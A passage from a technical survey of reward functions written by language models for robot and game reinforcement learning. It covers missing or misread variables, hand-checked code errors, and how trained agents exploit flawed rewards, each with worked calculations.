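| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Comments from a language model instead of a person | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

All three versions had the same description, so the description was enough to produce a superhuman agent, but not reliably. Human feedback made a large difference even though it added no variables. The same fields also supported two new tasks, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. The researchers judged both successful by watching the cars.

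*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* also examines how much the generated rewards differ. When the researchers adjusted only the weights of the terms, the average generated reward correlated almost perfectly with their best one, so the model was choosing much the same terms each time. This may be due to the fixed list of variables, the instruction to keep the number of terms to a minimum, or the model's prior assumptions about what matters in a race. Varying the length of the list would help to separate these explanations.

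The variables also helped another model compare policies. This judge agreed with human experts on 74% of pairs when it saw both the video and the recorded game data, with documentation for each field. It agreed on 71% with the data alone and 63% with the video alone. Two humans agreed with each other on 79%.

### What the reward can see in Minecraft

The block-building game Minecraft is a harder case because players explore a large world and may meet situations that nobody listed in advance. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, argue that complete environment code or a complete description isn't available for such a world. They give GPT-4 a description of the task, some information about the game, and a fixed list of inputs for the reward function:

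- the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, now and at the previous step
- changes in the agent's inventory since the previous step
- the agent's health
- the agent's location at every past step

The reward function also gets an empty dictionary where it can store information for later steps. In a task to find a tree, the reward code stored the distance to the tree at each step and rewarded the agent for getting closer. This kind of memory would also help with the earlier task of holding a cube up for two seconds.

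GPT-4 has little control over the size of the reward. It writes one function for final success or serious failure and another for intermediate progress, and the system keeps only their signs:

$$R = \operatorname{sgn}(\text{sparse}) + 0.1\,\operatorname{sgn}(\text{dense})$$

An agent that moves five blocks closer to a tree therefore gets the same 0.1 as one that moves slightly closer. Li, Yang and colleagues do this so that GPT-4 can focus on which situations to reward instead of tuning numbers. Language to Rewards also kept weights away from the model, but here the model can still write any condition on the variables it has.

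The search for diamonds shows how the list of inputs affected the rewards. The first reward paid the agent for moving, so the agent went back and forth to collect it. GPT-4 then used the record of past locations to reward visiting new places instead. The agent was also dying in lava, and a penalty for lost health had not taught it to avoid the lava, so GPT-4 added a penalty for lava that stayed in view. The agent then looked up or down, since the penalty applied only to visible lava. A third revision limited how far the agent could tilt its view, and it learned to turn left or right and continue searching.

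That last revision needs the angle of the agent's view, which is missing from the list of inputs in the paper's main text. Either the location input includes the angle or the list is incomplete. The revision also shows that GPT-4 could work around an awkward variable once another language model had analyzed the failed attempts and explained the problem. No input measured the distance to lava behind the agent or outside its view.

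Obtaining a diamond includes finding materials, making tools and mining. Li, Yang and colleagues report that their agent succeeded in 36.5% of attempts, and that their method clearly improved on sparse rewards and earlier dense ones. These results show the combined effect of the inputs, the fixed scale and the repeated revisions.

### Adding to the source code

Designers who do have source code can supplement it with a description of the robot. *STRIDE* follows Eureka's search but adds such a description for a two-legged robot with 16 joints that the researchers designed themselves. The description comes from a file in URDF, a standard format for listing a robot's parts and how they connect. It gives the model the order of the joints and the masses and dimensions of the body, which a reward for running may need and observation code often leaves out.

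With GPT-4o mini, *STRIDE* reports improvements over Eureka of around 250% on average when the robot sprints over flat, wavy and uneven ground. The robot description, a URDF file, may have contributed to this, but the prompt also asks for a running style like Usain Bolt's and gives target ranges for the hips, knees, ankles, shoulders and elbows. It specifies that the torso should lean forward by 20 to 25 degrees, each step should cover 2.5 to 3 metres, and the arms and legs should swing in opposite directions. Although *STRIDE* claims to need no task-specific prompts, these instructions practically describe the terms of a sprinting reward. The comparison with Eureka can't separate their effect from that of the robot description, and the experiments include no version without that description.

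One code example in the material added to the prompt reads a joint angle with `p.getJointState`, a function from the PyBullet simulator. The experiments run in Isaac Gym, so a model that copied the example exactly would write a reward that crashes.

Another supplement is a set of helper functions. Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, give GPT-4 Turbo a code description of the state, a one-sentence task and a small library for the whole family of tasks. A typical function calculates the distance between two points. They liken the library to the one in Language to Rewards, but their functions return values that the model can use in its own calculations. The library also gives the model hints about which calculations are likely to be useful. According to Sarukkai and colleagues, a person can write one in minutes and reuse it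 for every task in the family.

The model's output is also different from Eureka's. It writes a *progress function*, which returns one number for each subtask and indicates whether that number should rise or fall. For a task in which two hands turn a cup, one number might measure the grip on the handles and another the cup's rotation. The system divides the range of progress into bins and counts how often training has visited each one. The agent then receives

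$$R_{\text{total}} = R + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{c}}$$

where $R$ is the sparse reward for success, $c$ is the number of visits to the current bin and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. A bin with 100 visits pays ten times as much as one with 10,000, so the agent is drawn towards stages of the task it has rarely reached. The language model only has to decide which variables indicate progress, and it no longer has to balance the weights of a full reward.

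On the 20 two-handed tasks that Eureka used, this method reached an average success rate of 0.59 with four progress functions per task, slightly above Eureka's rate with 80 reward functions. It matched or beat Eureka on 13 of the tasks. Sarukkai and colleagues also report worse results when they used progress directly as the reward, or counted visits without a task-specific progress function. Those tests support combining progress with counting, but they don't measure the value of the library. The comparison with Eureka doesn't isolate the effect of the description either, because the two methods also differ in the form of the output and the reward mechanism.

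*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) likewise divides a task into short subtasks. It argues that methods which treat the task as a whole produce complicated rewards that then need human feedback or a long search to fix.

### A list that records which variables worked

The descriptions above stay the same throughout a search. Heng and colleagues instead give GPT-4 a table that changes after every round. They define a reward's *reward observation space* as the variables it uses and the operations it performs on them. Eureka carries only the best reward from each round into the next prompt. They worry that if that reward is mediocre, the model tends to produce variations of it and loses the information from earlier rounds.

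The table has a row for every state variable in the environment. One column counts how many rewards have used the variable, and another estimates how much it has contributed to success. After each reward that runs without failing, the system shares the success rate equally among the variables in it:

$$C_j \leftarrow C_j + \frac{F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))}{|V(R)|}$$

Here $V(R)$ is the set of variables that the reward $R$ uses, and $C_j$ is the running total for one of them. If a reward with six variables leads to a success rate of 0.6, each variable's total rises by 0.1. The prompt encourages GPT-4 to try variables with high totals and few uses.

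The formula doesn't distinguish useful variables from ineffective ones that appear in the same reward. It would give the ineffective `gripper_openness` in Text2Reward's final stacking reward as much credit as the position of the cube. These errors should partly average out over many different combinations of variables, but each search trains at most 80 rewards.

The search also separates choosing variables from writing reward terms with them. In odd-numbered rounds, or whenever the success rate is below a threshold, GPT-4 sees only the variables of the best reward and should choose different ones. In the other rounds, it keeps the variables and writes new terms with them. During a choosing round, the system hides the rest of the reward by cutting the code down to its first and last lines.

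The list of callable variables stays the same throughout this process, while the prompt changes to draw attention to different parts of it. Heng and colleagues expected this to help most in environments with many variables, so they left out Eureka's nine Isaac Gym tasks, which have relatively few.

With the same number of rounds and samples as Eureka, their method did better on nine of the 20 two-handed tasks, equally well on five and slightly worse on six. They attribute the six losses to thresholds that were too high, which kept the search choosing variables when it should have been improving the terms. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 on two of those tasks gave success rates of 0.54 and 1, against Eureka's 0.50 and 0.96. This is only weak evidence for their explanation, because they picked the new threshold after seeing the results.

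Their ablation on four tasks comes closest to testing a change in the description alone. Before the search, a separate language model rewrites the user's task sentence into a fixed template that covers the robot and objects, their initial conditions, the goal and what should happen after it. This improved the results only marginally. Adding the table helped more, and on one door-closing task the success rate rose from 0.37 to 0.59. But the table contains results from earlier training runs as well as variable names, so it is partly feedback rather than description.

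Even the rewriting step can add information. The model that performs it reads the code for the success test, which the reward-writing model never sees, and uses it to remove contradictions from the task sentence. If the test requires a door to pass a certain angle, the new description can include that requirement. Heng and colleagues also evaluated the other methods with the reconciled tasks to make the comparison fairer. The small gain suggests that, on these tasks, an unclear goal was not the model's main problem.

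## Variables that are missing, invented or misread

Some variable errors crash the reward code, while others produce a flawed reward without warning. Python raises an error if the code reads a variable that the environment lacks or adds two arrays with incompatible shapes. But if the code measures a distance in the wrong coordinates, or uses a rough substitute for a variable that the description left out, it still returns a number and training continues. Researchers have counted the errors that crash the code and can mostly repair them. The other errors are harder to count, and a few appear in rewards that Ma and colleagues publish as successes.

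### Errors that stop the program

Xie and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-4's rewards by hand, ten zero-shot and ten few-shot for each of ten ManiSkill2 tasks. In this test, GPT-4 got no error messages and no chance to repair its code.

| Result | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Misuses an attribute of another class | 6% | 4% |
| Invents an attribute | 3% | 2% |
| Has a syntax error or mismatched shapes | 3% | 3% |
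| Imports the wrong package function | 1% | 1% |
| Runs without error | 87% | 90% |

Most of the errors involve names, and GPT-4 more often attached a real name to the wrong object than made one up. The class summary makes this an easy mistake, because a `LinkObject`, such as a handle, returns its surface points through `get_world_pcd`, while an `ArticulateObject`, such as a whole cabinet, uses `get_pcd`. Even the expert reward printed for Push Chair calls `get_world_pcd` on the chair, which seems to be an `ArticulateObject`. The worked example in the few-shot prompt may have reduced failures slightly, from 13 to 10, but with 100 programs in each column, that difference could easily be chance.

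The last row of the original table is labelled "Correct", which means only that the program ran. GPT-4's zero-shot reward for Lift Cube would count as correct even though it puts the goal two centimetres too low.

The same limit applies to execution feedback, which cut the error rate from about 10% to near zero. The interpreter reports a problem only when a line fails to run, so GPT-4 never gets a message about the two centimetres. Simple tests of the output, like those in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, also miss such mistakes, since a wrong reward is still a single number of the right type. Feedback can even replace an error that stops the program with one that goes unreported. For example, if the code reads a contact force that doesn't exist, GPT-4 might respond to the error message by using the distance between gripper and cube instead.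 The program would then run and the error count would fall by one, even though nobody chose distance as a proxy for contact force.

### Keeping invented names out

Designers also try to prevent these errors in the prompt. Ma and colleagues follow their rule about attributes with a ban: "Under no circumstance can you introduce new input variables." In their version of Language to Rewards, one prompt lists the objects in the environment and forbids new ones, and the next forbids new functions and classes.

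The ban on objects is easier to obey because the prompt lists the valid names. For the task of opening a pen, there are fourteen: two palms, ten fingers, the pen and its cap. In Eureka, GPT-4 has to work out the valid names from source code. The prompt's general example of a reward function doesn't help, because its inputs, `object_pos` and `goal_pos`, don't exist in the Humanoid extract.

Later systems therefore have a person or the model itself list the variables. *MLREF* has the model list the relevant state variables, with their types, uses and shapes, before it writes any reward code. The prompt includes a warning that function inputs may be aliases that the reward cannot read, as `dof_force` is in the Humanoid code. The model can still make mistakes in the list.

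*Text2Touch* (2025) applies Eureka's approach to a robot hand with touch sensing, in an environment with more than 70 variables. Its prompt keeps the environment code but replaces the general example of a function signature with one that lists the name and type of every available variable. According to the paper, this greatly reduced code failures and improved the trained policies. Most of the names were presumably in the code already, so the benefit probably came from making them easier to find. Fewer failures also leave more working candidates in each round, which could explain part of the improvement in the policies.

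Wei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model*, add an analysis step for a less familiar domain, coordinating trucks that drive in close groups to save fuel. The model first goes through the environment code to work out how its variables relate to the states, actions and other parts of the learning problem. They report that this lowers the rate of code errors. They argue that earlier methods, mostly developed on common robot tasks, are more likely to produce invented content in specialised domains that the model understands less well.

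An experiment with car software supports the idea that models need the actual names. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Codex on a program that turns off the wipers when the hood opens. Like reward code, the program has to read named quantities from a machine. The baseline prompt named the standard that defines the car's signals but didn't list the signals, and all three models used signals that don't exist. Over five rounds of repair, scores for closeness to a working solution rose from 0.1–0.2 to 0.4–0.5, but fixing one error sometimes caused several new ones.

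The prompt may explain the contrast with Text2Reward, where repair removed nearly all the errors. Xie and colleagues put the valid names in the class summary, so GPT-4 could look up the right one after a failure. Without such a list, an error message only rules out one guess, and the model has to guess again.

Models could also admit that they don't know a name, but they tend to guess. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) says one reason is that many evaluations reward an answer over a refusal. It also cites unstated assumptions about the environment where the code will run, which fits the trouble with `env.dt` in *Hyperagents*.

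Banning new names doesn't solve the problem when the list lacks a variable that the task needs. The model still has to return a reward, so it can only leave the quantity out or build a proxy from the listed variables. The ban may therefore replace crashes with silent errors. An invented name can at least show the designer what is missing. If five of sixteen programs crash because they read `self.contact_force`, the designer has good reason to check whether the simulator can provide it. Neither Eureka's prompts nor the listing step in *MLREF* asks the model to name variables it needs but doesn't have.

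### A missing grasp test

A constructed version of Lift Cube shows the damage a proxy can do. Suppose the designer removes `check_grasp` from the class summary. To reward a grasp without it, the model writes a term that gives 1 whenever the gripper is closed and within 3 centimetres of the cube's centre. The other terms are based on the printed rewards: $1-\tanh(5d)$ for being close to the cube, and up to 1 for the fraction of the height that the cube has risen while grasped.

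The cube is 4 centimetres wide. If the gripper closes its fingers in the air and rests them on top of the cube, they are about 2 centimetres from its centre. The reward per step is then

$$1-\tanh(5\times 0.02)+1 \approx 0.90+1 = 1.90$$

With the real grasp test, the same pose earns 0.90. Actually grasping the cube on the table earns 2.00 with either test, so a real grasp gains only 0.10 more per step under the proxy, compared with 1.10 under the real test.

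Lifting still gives a higher reward, 3.00 per step while the cube is raised. But the agent has to open its fingers first, and it loses 1 at every step until it closes them around the cube. Early in training, the agent varies its actions at random. Most of these variations open the fingers without leading to a lift, which lowers the reward, so the algorithm learns to keep the fingers closed.

The agent may not prefer lifting even after discovering it. Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually multiply a future reward by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ for each step of delay, so a reward ten steps away counts for $\gamma^{10}$ of its value. For ManiSkill2, Xie and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.85 with one algorithm and 0.95 with another. The table compares the two behaviors under assumed timings and rewards: five steps at 0.90 per step to open the fingers and grasp the cube, ten steps of lifting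 at an average of 2.50, and 3.00 per step from then on.

| Discounted total reward | $\gamma = 0.85$ | $\gamma = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rest closed fingers on the cube, real grasp test | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Rest closed fingers on the cube, proxy | 12.7 | 38.0 |
| Open, grasp, lift and hold | 11.0 | 47.4 |

With the real test, lifting the cube is worth more than resting on it at both discount factors. With the proxy and a discount factor of 0.85, resting is worth more, so an agent that optimised this reward perfectly would never lift. At 0.95, lifting is worth more, and the only obstacle is the difficulty of discovering how to do it.

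GPT-4 might avoid this problem even without `check_grasp`. The summary includes the cube's position, and a cube that rises with the gripper is probably in its grip, so the reward could give the grasp bonus only once the cube has left the table. That would give less help with the grasp itself, but a closed gripper resting on the cube would no longer trigger the bonus. A model can still write a good reward when a variable is missing, but the reward's quality then depends on which proxy the model chooses.

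### The right name with the wrong meaning

Reward code can also use a real variable incorrectly. The class summary lists two methods that return points on a handle's surface, `get_world_pcd` and `get_local_pcd`. The local version gives positions relative to the handle. If the code subtracts these from the gripper's position in world coordinates, the array shapes match, so the program runs, but the reward draws the gripper towards the world origin instead of the handle.

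Missing units cause the same kind of problem. The default `max_angle` of 85 in `check_grasp` is evidently in degrees, while simulators usually measure joint angles in radians. The summary gives no unit for joint positions, so a model could reasonably compare a joint position with 30, meaning degrees. If the position is in radians, 30 is almost five full turns. An ordinary joint would never reach it, so that part of the reward would never apply.

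Signs are even easier to get wrong. In the expert reward for Push Chair, a variable named `disp_chair_to_target` holds the chair's position minus the target's, so it points from the target to the chair, the opposite of what its name suggests. The code then calls SciPy's `cosine` function, which returns one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. These two reversals cancel, so the reward correctly favours movement towards the target. GPT-4's few-shot reward has both reversals too. Correcting only one of them would make the code look tidier, but the reward would then penalise the chair for approaching its target.

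Eureka's penalty on fast spinning, which GPT-4 added after its first reward for turning an object in a robot hand, really is the wrong way round. Above a threshold of 5, the penalty is

$$p = e^{-10(\omega-5)}$$

where $\omega$ is the object's turning speed. The penalty is nearly 1 just above the threshold, 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and less than 0.01 at 5.5. The agent can avoid it by spinning the object faster. The figure with which Ma and colleagues illustrate improvements to a reward contains the same formula with different numbers.

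The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after this change. Ma and colleagues give each intermediate reward only one training run, so the increase may be luck. A penalty in a narrow band of speeds might also have helped by accident. The training statistics that Eureka sends back might not reveal the mistake, because a careful policy would also produce a penalty near zero.

Another printed reward for the same task misreads the object's orientation. The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers, called a quaternion, and reversing the sign of all four leaves the orientation unchanged. GPT-4's code multiplies each of the object's numbers by the matching number for the goal and adds the results. The sum is 1 or −1 when the orientations match and 0 when they are half a turn apart. The table, calculated from the printed code, compares the rotation term of the reward that scored 9.29 with that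 of a reward that Ma and colleagues present as a discovery.

| Sum | Distance from the goal orientation | Reward that scored 9.29 | Reward presented as a discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 120 degrees | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 180 degrees | Almost 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 120 degrees | Almost 0 | 1.28 |
| −1 | None | Almost 0 | 1.65 |

Both columns treat the two matching cases differently. In the last column, an object half a turn from the goal can earn as much reward as one that matches it exactly. The code comment that the quantity behind this term stays between 0 and 1 is wrong for negative sums.

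This is the reward with a correlation of −0.26 with the expert reward. Ma and colleagues suggest that such rewards reflect design principles that run counter to human intuition. A simpler explanation, based on the code, is that GPT-4 misread the quaternion. The reward still outperformed the expert's, possibly because its rotation term rises steadily as the sum falls from 0.5 to −1, and a sum of −1 also corresponds to a correct orientation. The negative correlation is therefore still evidence that GPT-4 didn't copy the expert's formula, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 found a counterintuitive design principle.

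Such errors survive because Eureka keeps whichever program trains the best policy. This filters out mistakes that ruin the behavior but keeps those that do no harm or happen to help. That is fine for a designer who only wants a good policy in that simulator, but riskier for one who reuses the reward elsewhere, because the new environment may handle the sign of a quaternion differently.

Many of these mistakes could be found without training a policy. A designer can run the reward function on two states that differ in one variable and check that the better state gets the higher reward. Comparing speeds of 5.1 and 6 would expose the upside-down penalty, and reversing all the signs of a quaternion would expose the orientation error. However, whoever chooses the states needs to know what the variable means.

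Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, automate a related check for ordinary programs. They sample many programs for one problem, run them on tests that the system generates, and group those with identical outputs. The share of programs in the largest group measures confidence in the answer. On a benchmark of programming problems, discarding low-confidence answers cut the error rate among those returned from about 65% to 2%.

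This wouldn't work directly on rewards, because two good rewards can give different numbers for the same state. A designer could instead compare how the programs rank a set of states, or compare an intermediate quantity such as the height the cube still has to rise. Checking for agreement would catch occasional slips but not a misunderstanding that most of the programs share. If the description doesn't say that height refers to the cube's centre, the largest group of agreeing programs may well have the wrong height.

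### Task descriptions that contradict the score

Sometimes the model reads the description correctly, but the description itself is wrong. Four of Eureka's two-handed tasks involve doors, and Ma and colleagues print the description and fitness function for each.

| Task | What the description asks for | Success condition for `door_handle_dist` |
|---|---|---|
| DoorCloseInward | Opening a closed door | Below 0.5 |
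| DoorCloseOutward | Opening a closed door | Below 0.5 |
| DoorOpenInward | Closing an open door | Above 0.5 |
| DoorOpenOutward | Closing an open door | Below 0.5 |

Each of the four descriptions contradicts its task's name. If the variable measures the distance between the handles of a double door, as its name suggests, a small value means the door is closed. On that reading, the success condition matches the task's name rather than the description in the first three tasks. In DoorOpenOutward, it matches the description instead, unless the sign in the paper is a misprint.

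The description of the Switch task mentions two hands and a bottle, although the task is to press buttons. The CatchOver2Underarm description repeats the TwoCatchUnderarm text almost word for word and describes a task with two objects, but the task's success condition checks a single distance. Including the door tasks, at least six of the twenty descriptions in this benchmark contain a visible error or contradiction. Ma and colleagues used the official descriptions where they could, so the mistakes probably came from the benchmark.

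None of this produces an error message. Each door description begins with the name of the task, so GPT-4 had one hint that the door should close and another that it should open. Eureka can recover because it samples many programs, and even if only a few follow the name, one of those can be selected. Its feedback prompt also includes an instruction to rewrite the whole reward if the success rate stays near zero. A method that writes one reward and trains on it lacks these safeguards.

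Heng and colleagues' rewriting step removes contradictions like these. It may have helped so little because their search already chose rewards that matched the success test. It should help more in methods that train only a few rewards.

The feedback can contain misleading names. For the robot hand, Eureka reports a `success_rate` that climbs to 9.29 because it is a count of consecutive successes. For the Humanoid, it labels the forward speed `consecutive_successes`. When Ma and colleagues start from the expert reward for pouring water, the feedback lists a `right_hand_dist_reward` that is a distance, which the reward subtracts. Rewriting the reward to raise this number would move the hand away from the kettle. In the printed sessions, GPT-4 seems to have interpreted the first two labels correctly, at least in treating a rising number as progress.

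### Finding out what is missing

These checks are still necessary with newer models. *medR* (2026) gave several language models, including GPT-5, open-ended prompts to write reward code for learning medical treatment policies from existing patient records. The results were consistently worse than those of the paper's own method, which puts the model's knowledge into a more structured reward. In the sepsis task, GPT-5's reward scored 0.73 on survival but 0.50 on competence, which *medR* interprets as good outcomes achieved through inefficient or unsafe treatment. The comparison doesn't show whether the rewards lacked variables, misread them or combined them badly. But a hospital can't try sixteen policies on patients and keep the best one, so it has to find such errors before using the policy.

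Work on learning rewards from demonstrations offers ways to look for missing variables. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that people control the things they care about, so when someone demonstrates a task several times, the quantities that matter to them should vary less than those they ignore. The method uses Bayesian model selection to judge which set of quantities the person might have ignored best fits the variation, and the robot asks about the quantities that are uncertain.

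In Lift Cube, for example, a person might hold the arm almost still at the end of every demonstration. The low variation in joint speed would suggest that stillness matters, a condition GPT-4 left out of its zero-shot reward. But low variation can be misleading, since a quantity may stay constant only because nothing in the scene could change it.

The number of possible sets doubles with every added quantity, from 1,024 for ten quantities to about a million for twenty. The method therefore starts with only the quantities relevant to the task. It could help a designer notice that a listed quantity belongs in the reward, but it couldn't reveal one missing from the list, such as the force on the fingers, which the simulator never recorded.

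*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses that harder case. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works out a reward from an expert's behavior. If the expert acts differently in two situations that look identical in the records, the expert may have responded to something the records lack. The paper's method gives each recorded sequence a hidden factor that represents all the missing information, and estimates how much that factor must contribute to explain the expert's actions, without trying to reconstruct the missing values.

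Friction in the cube task would suit this approach. Suppose a person squeezes the cube harder in some demonstrations than in others, even though the recorded positions and speeds are the same. A hidden factor that stays constant within each demonstration could represent how slippery the cube is. The designer would learn that the records probably lack something, but would still have to work out that it is friction. The difference could also come from an inconsistent demonstrator or from two people with different habits.

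Both methods need demonstrations, which Text2Reward was designed to do without. A few demonstrations might still be worth collecting to check the description, since they can reveal a missing variable before anyone spends hours training a policy without it.

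## Variables that let the agent earn reward without doing the task

A variable can also cause trouble when the description includes it and the model reads it correctly. If the agent can change the variable without doing the task, a reward based on it pays for the wrong behavior. This happens in four steps:

1. The environment description includes the variable, or the model guesses its name.
2. The model rewards it, because its name suggests the task.
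3. The agent can raise it without doing the task.
4. Training finds that behavior and settles on it.

Describing a variable does not by itself create an exploit. The model may not use the variable, as when GPT-4 left joint speeds out of its first Lift Cube reward. Other terms may outweigh the reward from the shortcut, or the agent may never try it. But an exploit doesn't have to earn the most reward for the agent to learn it. The agent may find it first, as it did when the grasp test was missing and it rested its fingers on the cube.

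### A reward for waving a leg

In one Text2Reward task, the four-legged Ant must stay in place while waving its right front leg. The reward code that Xie and colleagues print adds 0.2 times the absolute angular velocity of that leg's joint and 0.2 times that of its ankle. The other terms penalize moving or turning the torso, changing its height, and moving the other three legs. The code doesn't measure how far the leg swings or whether the foot leaves the ground.

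The following calculation is not from the paper. Suppose the leg joint swings in a sine motion with amplitude $A$ and frequency $f$. It travels an angle of $4A$ in each cycle, so its mean speed is $4Af$. A wide, slow swing therefore earns the same reward as a narrow, fast one with the same $Af$. The table leaves out the ankle and the penalties.

| Motion of the leg joint | Mean speed (rad/s) | Reward per step | Peak acceleration (rad/s²) |
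|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of 0.5 rad at 1 Hz | 2.0 | 0.40 | 20 |
| Tremor of 0.1 rad at 8 Hz | 3.2 | 0.64 | 253 |
| Wave of 0.5 rad at 3.58 Hz | 7.2 | 1.43 | 253 |

The tremor, which moves about six degrees to each side, earns 60% more reward than the slow wave. The first three steps are complete on paper.

But the trained policy apparently did wave. Xie and colleagues watched 100 attempts and judged 95 of them successful, and they are unlikely to have accepted a six-degree tremor. The last column suggests why the policy waved. The tremor needs almost 13 times the peak acceleration of the slow wave, and a motor that strong could also swing the leg through the full half radian at 3.58 Hz, which earns more than twice as much reward as the tremor. If motor strength is the main limit, a wide, fast wave earns the most reward. This ignores gravity, friction and the floor, so it is only a plausible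 explanation.

The reward for Hopper's back flip has a similar weakness. It rewards the angular velocity of the foot joint, with a code comment that this "means a flip is happening", but the variable measures how fast the foot bends relative to the leg. A Hopper that hops forward upright while wagging its foot would earn reward from both this term and the one for forward speed, and no term measures whether the body turns over. Xie and colleagues nevertheless counted all 100 attempts as successful back flips. It isn't clear from the printed code why the policy flipped, but it evidently didn't learn this shortcut.

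### Movement, posture and contact

Speed variables are risky because an agent can often produce speed by moving without doing the task. The clearest documented case, in which all four steps occurred, is the Minecraft agent that moved back and forth to collect a reward for moving.

*Language-Model-Assisted Bi-Level Programming for Reward Learning from Internet Videos* (2024) contains a possible case of jitter. A simulated ant had to move forward in high jumps like a jumping spider, and the language model was given the environment's observation code, as in Eureka. After the ant was trained on the first reward, the feedback was that it "seems stuck in a vibrating state", and the model added a reward for exceeding a certain height. The vibration may have been a way to collect reward or the failed movements of a policy that hadn't learned to jump. Telling these apart would require the value of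 each reward term while the ant vibrated.

Rewards for posture can pay an agent for doing nothing. Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, present a system in which language models write the whole learning problem, including the observations, actions, reward and conditions for ending an episode. They compare it with general coding agents and print parts of the agents' failed designs. In one, Claude wrote this reward for a walking humanoid:

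$$r = 3.5\tanh(v)\,u\,h + 1.0\,u + 0.8\,h + 0.5\,z - \text{penalties}$$

Here $v$ is forward speed, and $u$, $h$ and $z$ measure how upright the robot is, how well it faces the target direction and how close it is to the right height. If these three measures range from 0 to 1, a robot that stands still gets 2.3 per step, 40% of the maximum of 5.8. Ending the episode early subtracts 8 from the reward, so the first attempts at walking are risky.

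Je-Gal and colleagues classify this as a learning failure. They attribute it to the code multiplying the robot's speed by its posture and heading, which gives a still-clumsy robot little credit for moving forward. That is plausible, but the calculation adds a second reason. The posture variables serve both as multipliers and as separate bonuses, and the robot can earn the bonuses by standing still. A policy that learned to stand and never walked would fit either explanation.

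Some designs for the Ant mixed two frames of reference. The observations gave velocity relative to the robot's body, but the reward was for velocity along a fixed direction in the world, and the designs didn't specify a conversion. If the code used the body-relative velocity for the reward, an ant running in circles would count as moving forward the whole time. A separate term for heading would reduce its reward only while it faced the wrong way.

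A brief search found no case of an agent jittering to collect contact rewards under model-written reward code. A similar problem occurs in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025), whose reward isn't presented as the work of a language model. It rewards a four-legged robot for keeping its feet on footstep targets, not slipping and moving smoothly. The robot could get the maximum for all three by staying where it is, so the reward includes a term to prevent this.

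### Success flags and counters

A flag such as `check_grasp` indicates whether a condition currently holds, so rewarding it at every step gives the agent an incentive to keep that condition true. In one documented case, the Text2Reward robot stacked a cube and then wouldn't let go of it.

GPT-4's bonus of 1.0 per step for a static cabinet door creates a worse incentive, because the same reward pays only 0.4 for each radian the door opens. Suppose the door has to turn by 1 radian. While it moves, the agent loses the bonus and gets back an average of 0.2 per step, for a net loss of 0.8. Once the door is open and static, the agent earns 0.4 more per step than it did with the door shut. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ and $n$ steps of opening, the effort pays off only if

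$$0.4\,\gamma^n > 0.8\,(1-\gamma^n), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma^n > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

At $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent should open the door only if it can do so within seven steps, and at $\gamma = 0.85$ only within two. This calculation ignores the penalties on distance and on the robot's actions.

The hidden speed threshold inside `check_static` may explain why policies nevertheless learned this task quickly. If a slowly opening door still counts as static, the agent keeps the bonus whether it opens the door or leaves it closed, and only opening it earns additional reward. The same reward function could therefore fail in a simulator with a stricter threshold.

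Counters could cause similar problems. In Isaac Gym, `progress_buf` counts the steps since the episode began, but a language model could mistake it for a measure of progress on the task. If the reward increased with this count, the robot would earn more just by keeping the episode going. A brief search found no documented case of an agent inflating a success counter in model-written reward code. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because researchers rarely publish the reward functions they reject.

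A model can also make other rewards conditional on a flag, which removes some exploits but can prevent learning. Je-Gal and colleagues print a reward function that Claude wrote for lifting an object with a robot arm. It rewards height only if `is_grasped` is true, so the agent can't collect that reward by knocking the object upward. But the agent gets no reward for lifting until it grasps the object. Before then, another term provides a reward of up to 1 per step if the gripper is within 10 centimetres of the object and its fingers are about 4 centimetres apart. An arm could collect this by hovering beside the object with its fingers open.

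### Readings that the simulator gets wrong

Sometimes the agent can raise a variable because the simulator miscalculates it. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends Eureka to policies that have to work on physical robots. In one task, a robot hand turns a cube in its palm as many times as possible. The simulator sometimes produced extreme readings of the cube's angular velocity, so a reward proportional to that reading could have been enormous for rotation that never happened.

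The researchers dealt with this in the task description by asking for a speed of around 0.25 radians per second, while allowing faster rotation. They also limited the credit for speed in the fitness function to 0.25. GPT-4's final reward pays the following for an angular velocity $\omega$ above 0.25:

$$0.25 + 1 - e^{0.25-\omega}$$

A reading of 0.25 earns 0.25, a reading of 1 earns 0.78, and a reading of 100 earns 1.25. The reward therefore still favors faster rotation, although a note with the prompt states that the policy is not explicitly rewarded for it. The reward does limit the gain from a false reading, because even a reading of 100 earns only 1.25. The best policy did learn to rotate the real cube, turning it by an average of 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, or about 0.47 radians per second.

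This artefact is documented in a variable that a model-written reward uses, but the researchers anticipated the exploit rather than observing it after training. A brief search found no published case of a policy trained on model-written reward code exploiting such a reading.

*DrEureka* also notes that a policy can often get a higher score in simulation by overexerting the simulated motors or moving unnaturally. Eureka selects rewards by that score, so its search tends to favor rewards without penalties for motor effort and may remove such penalties when the language model had included them.

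### The faster runner that people liked less

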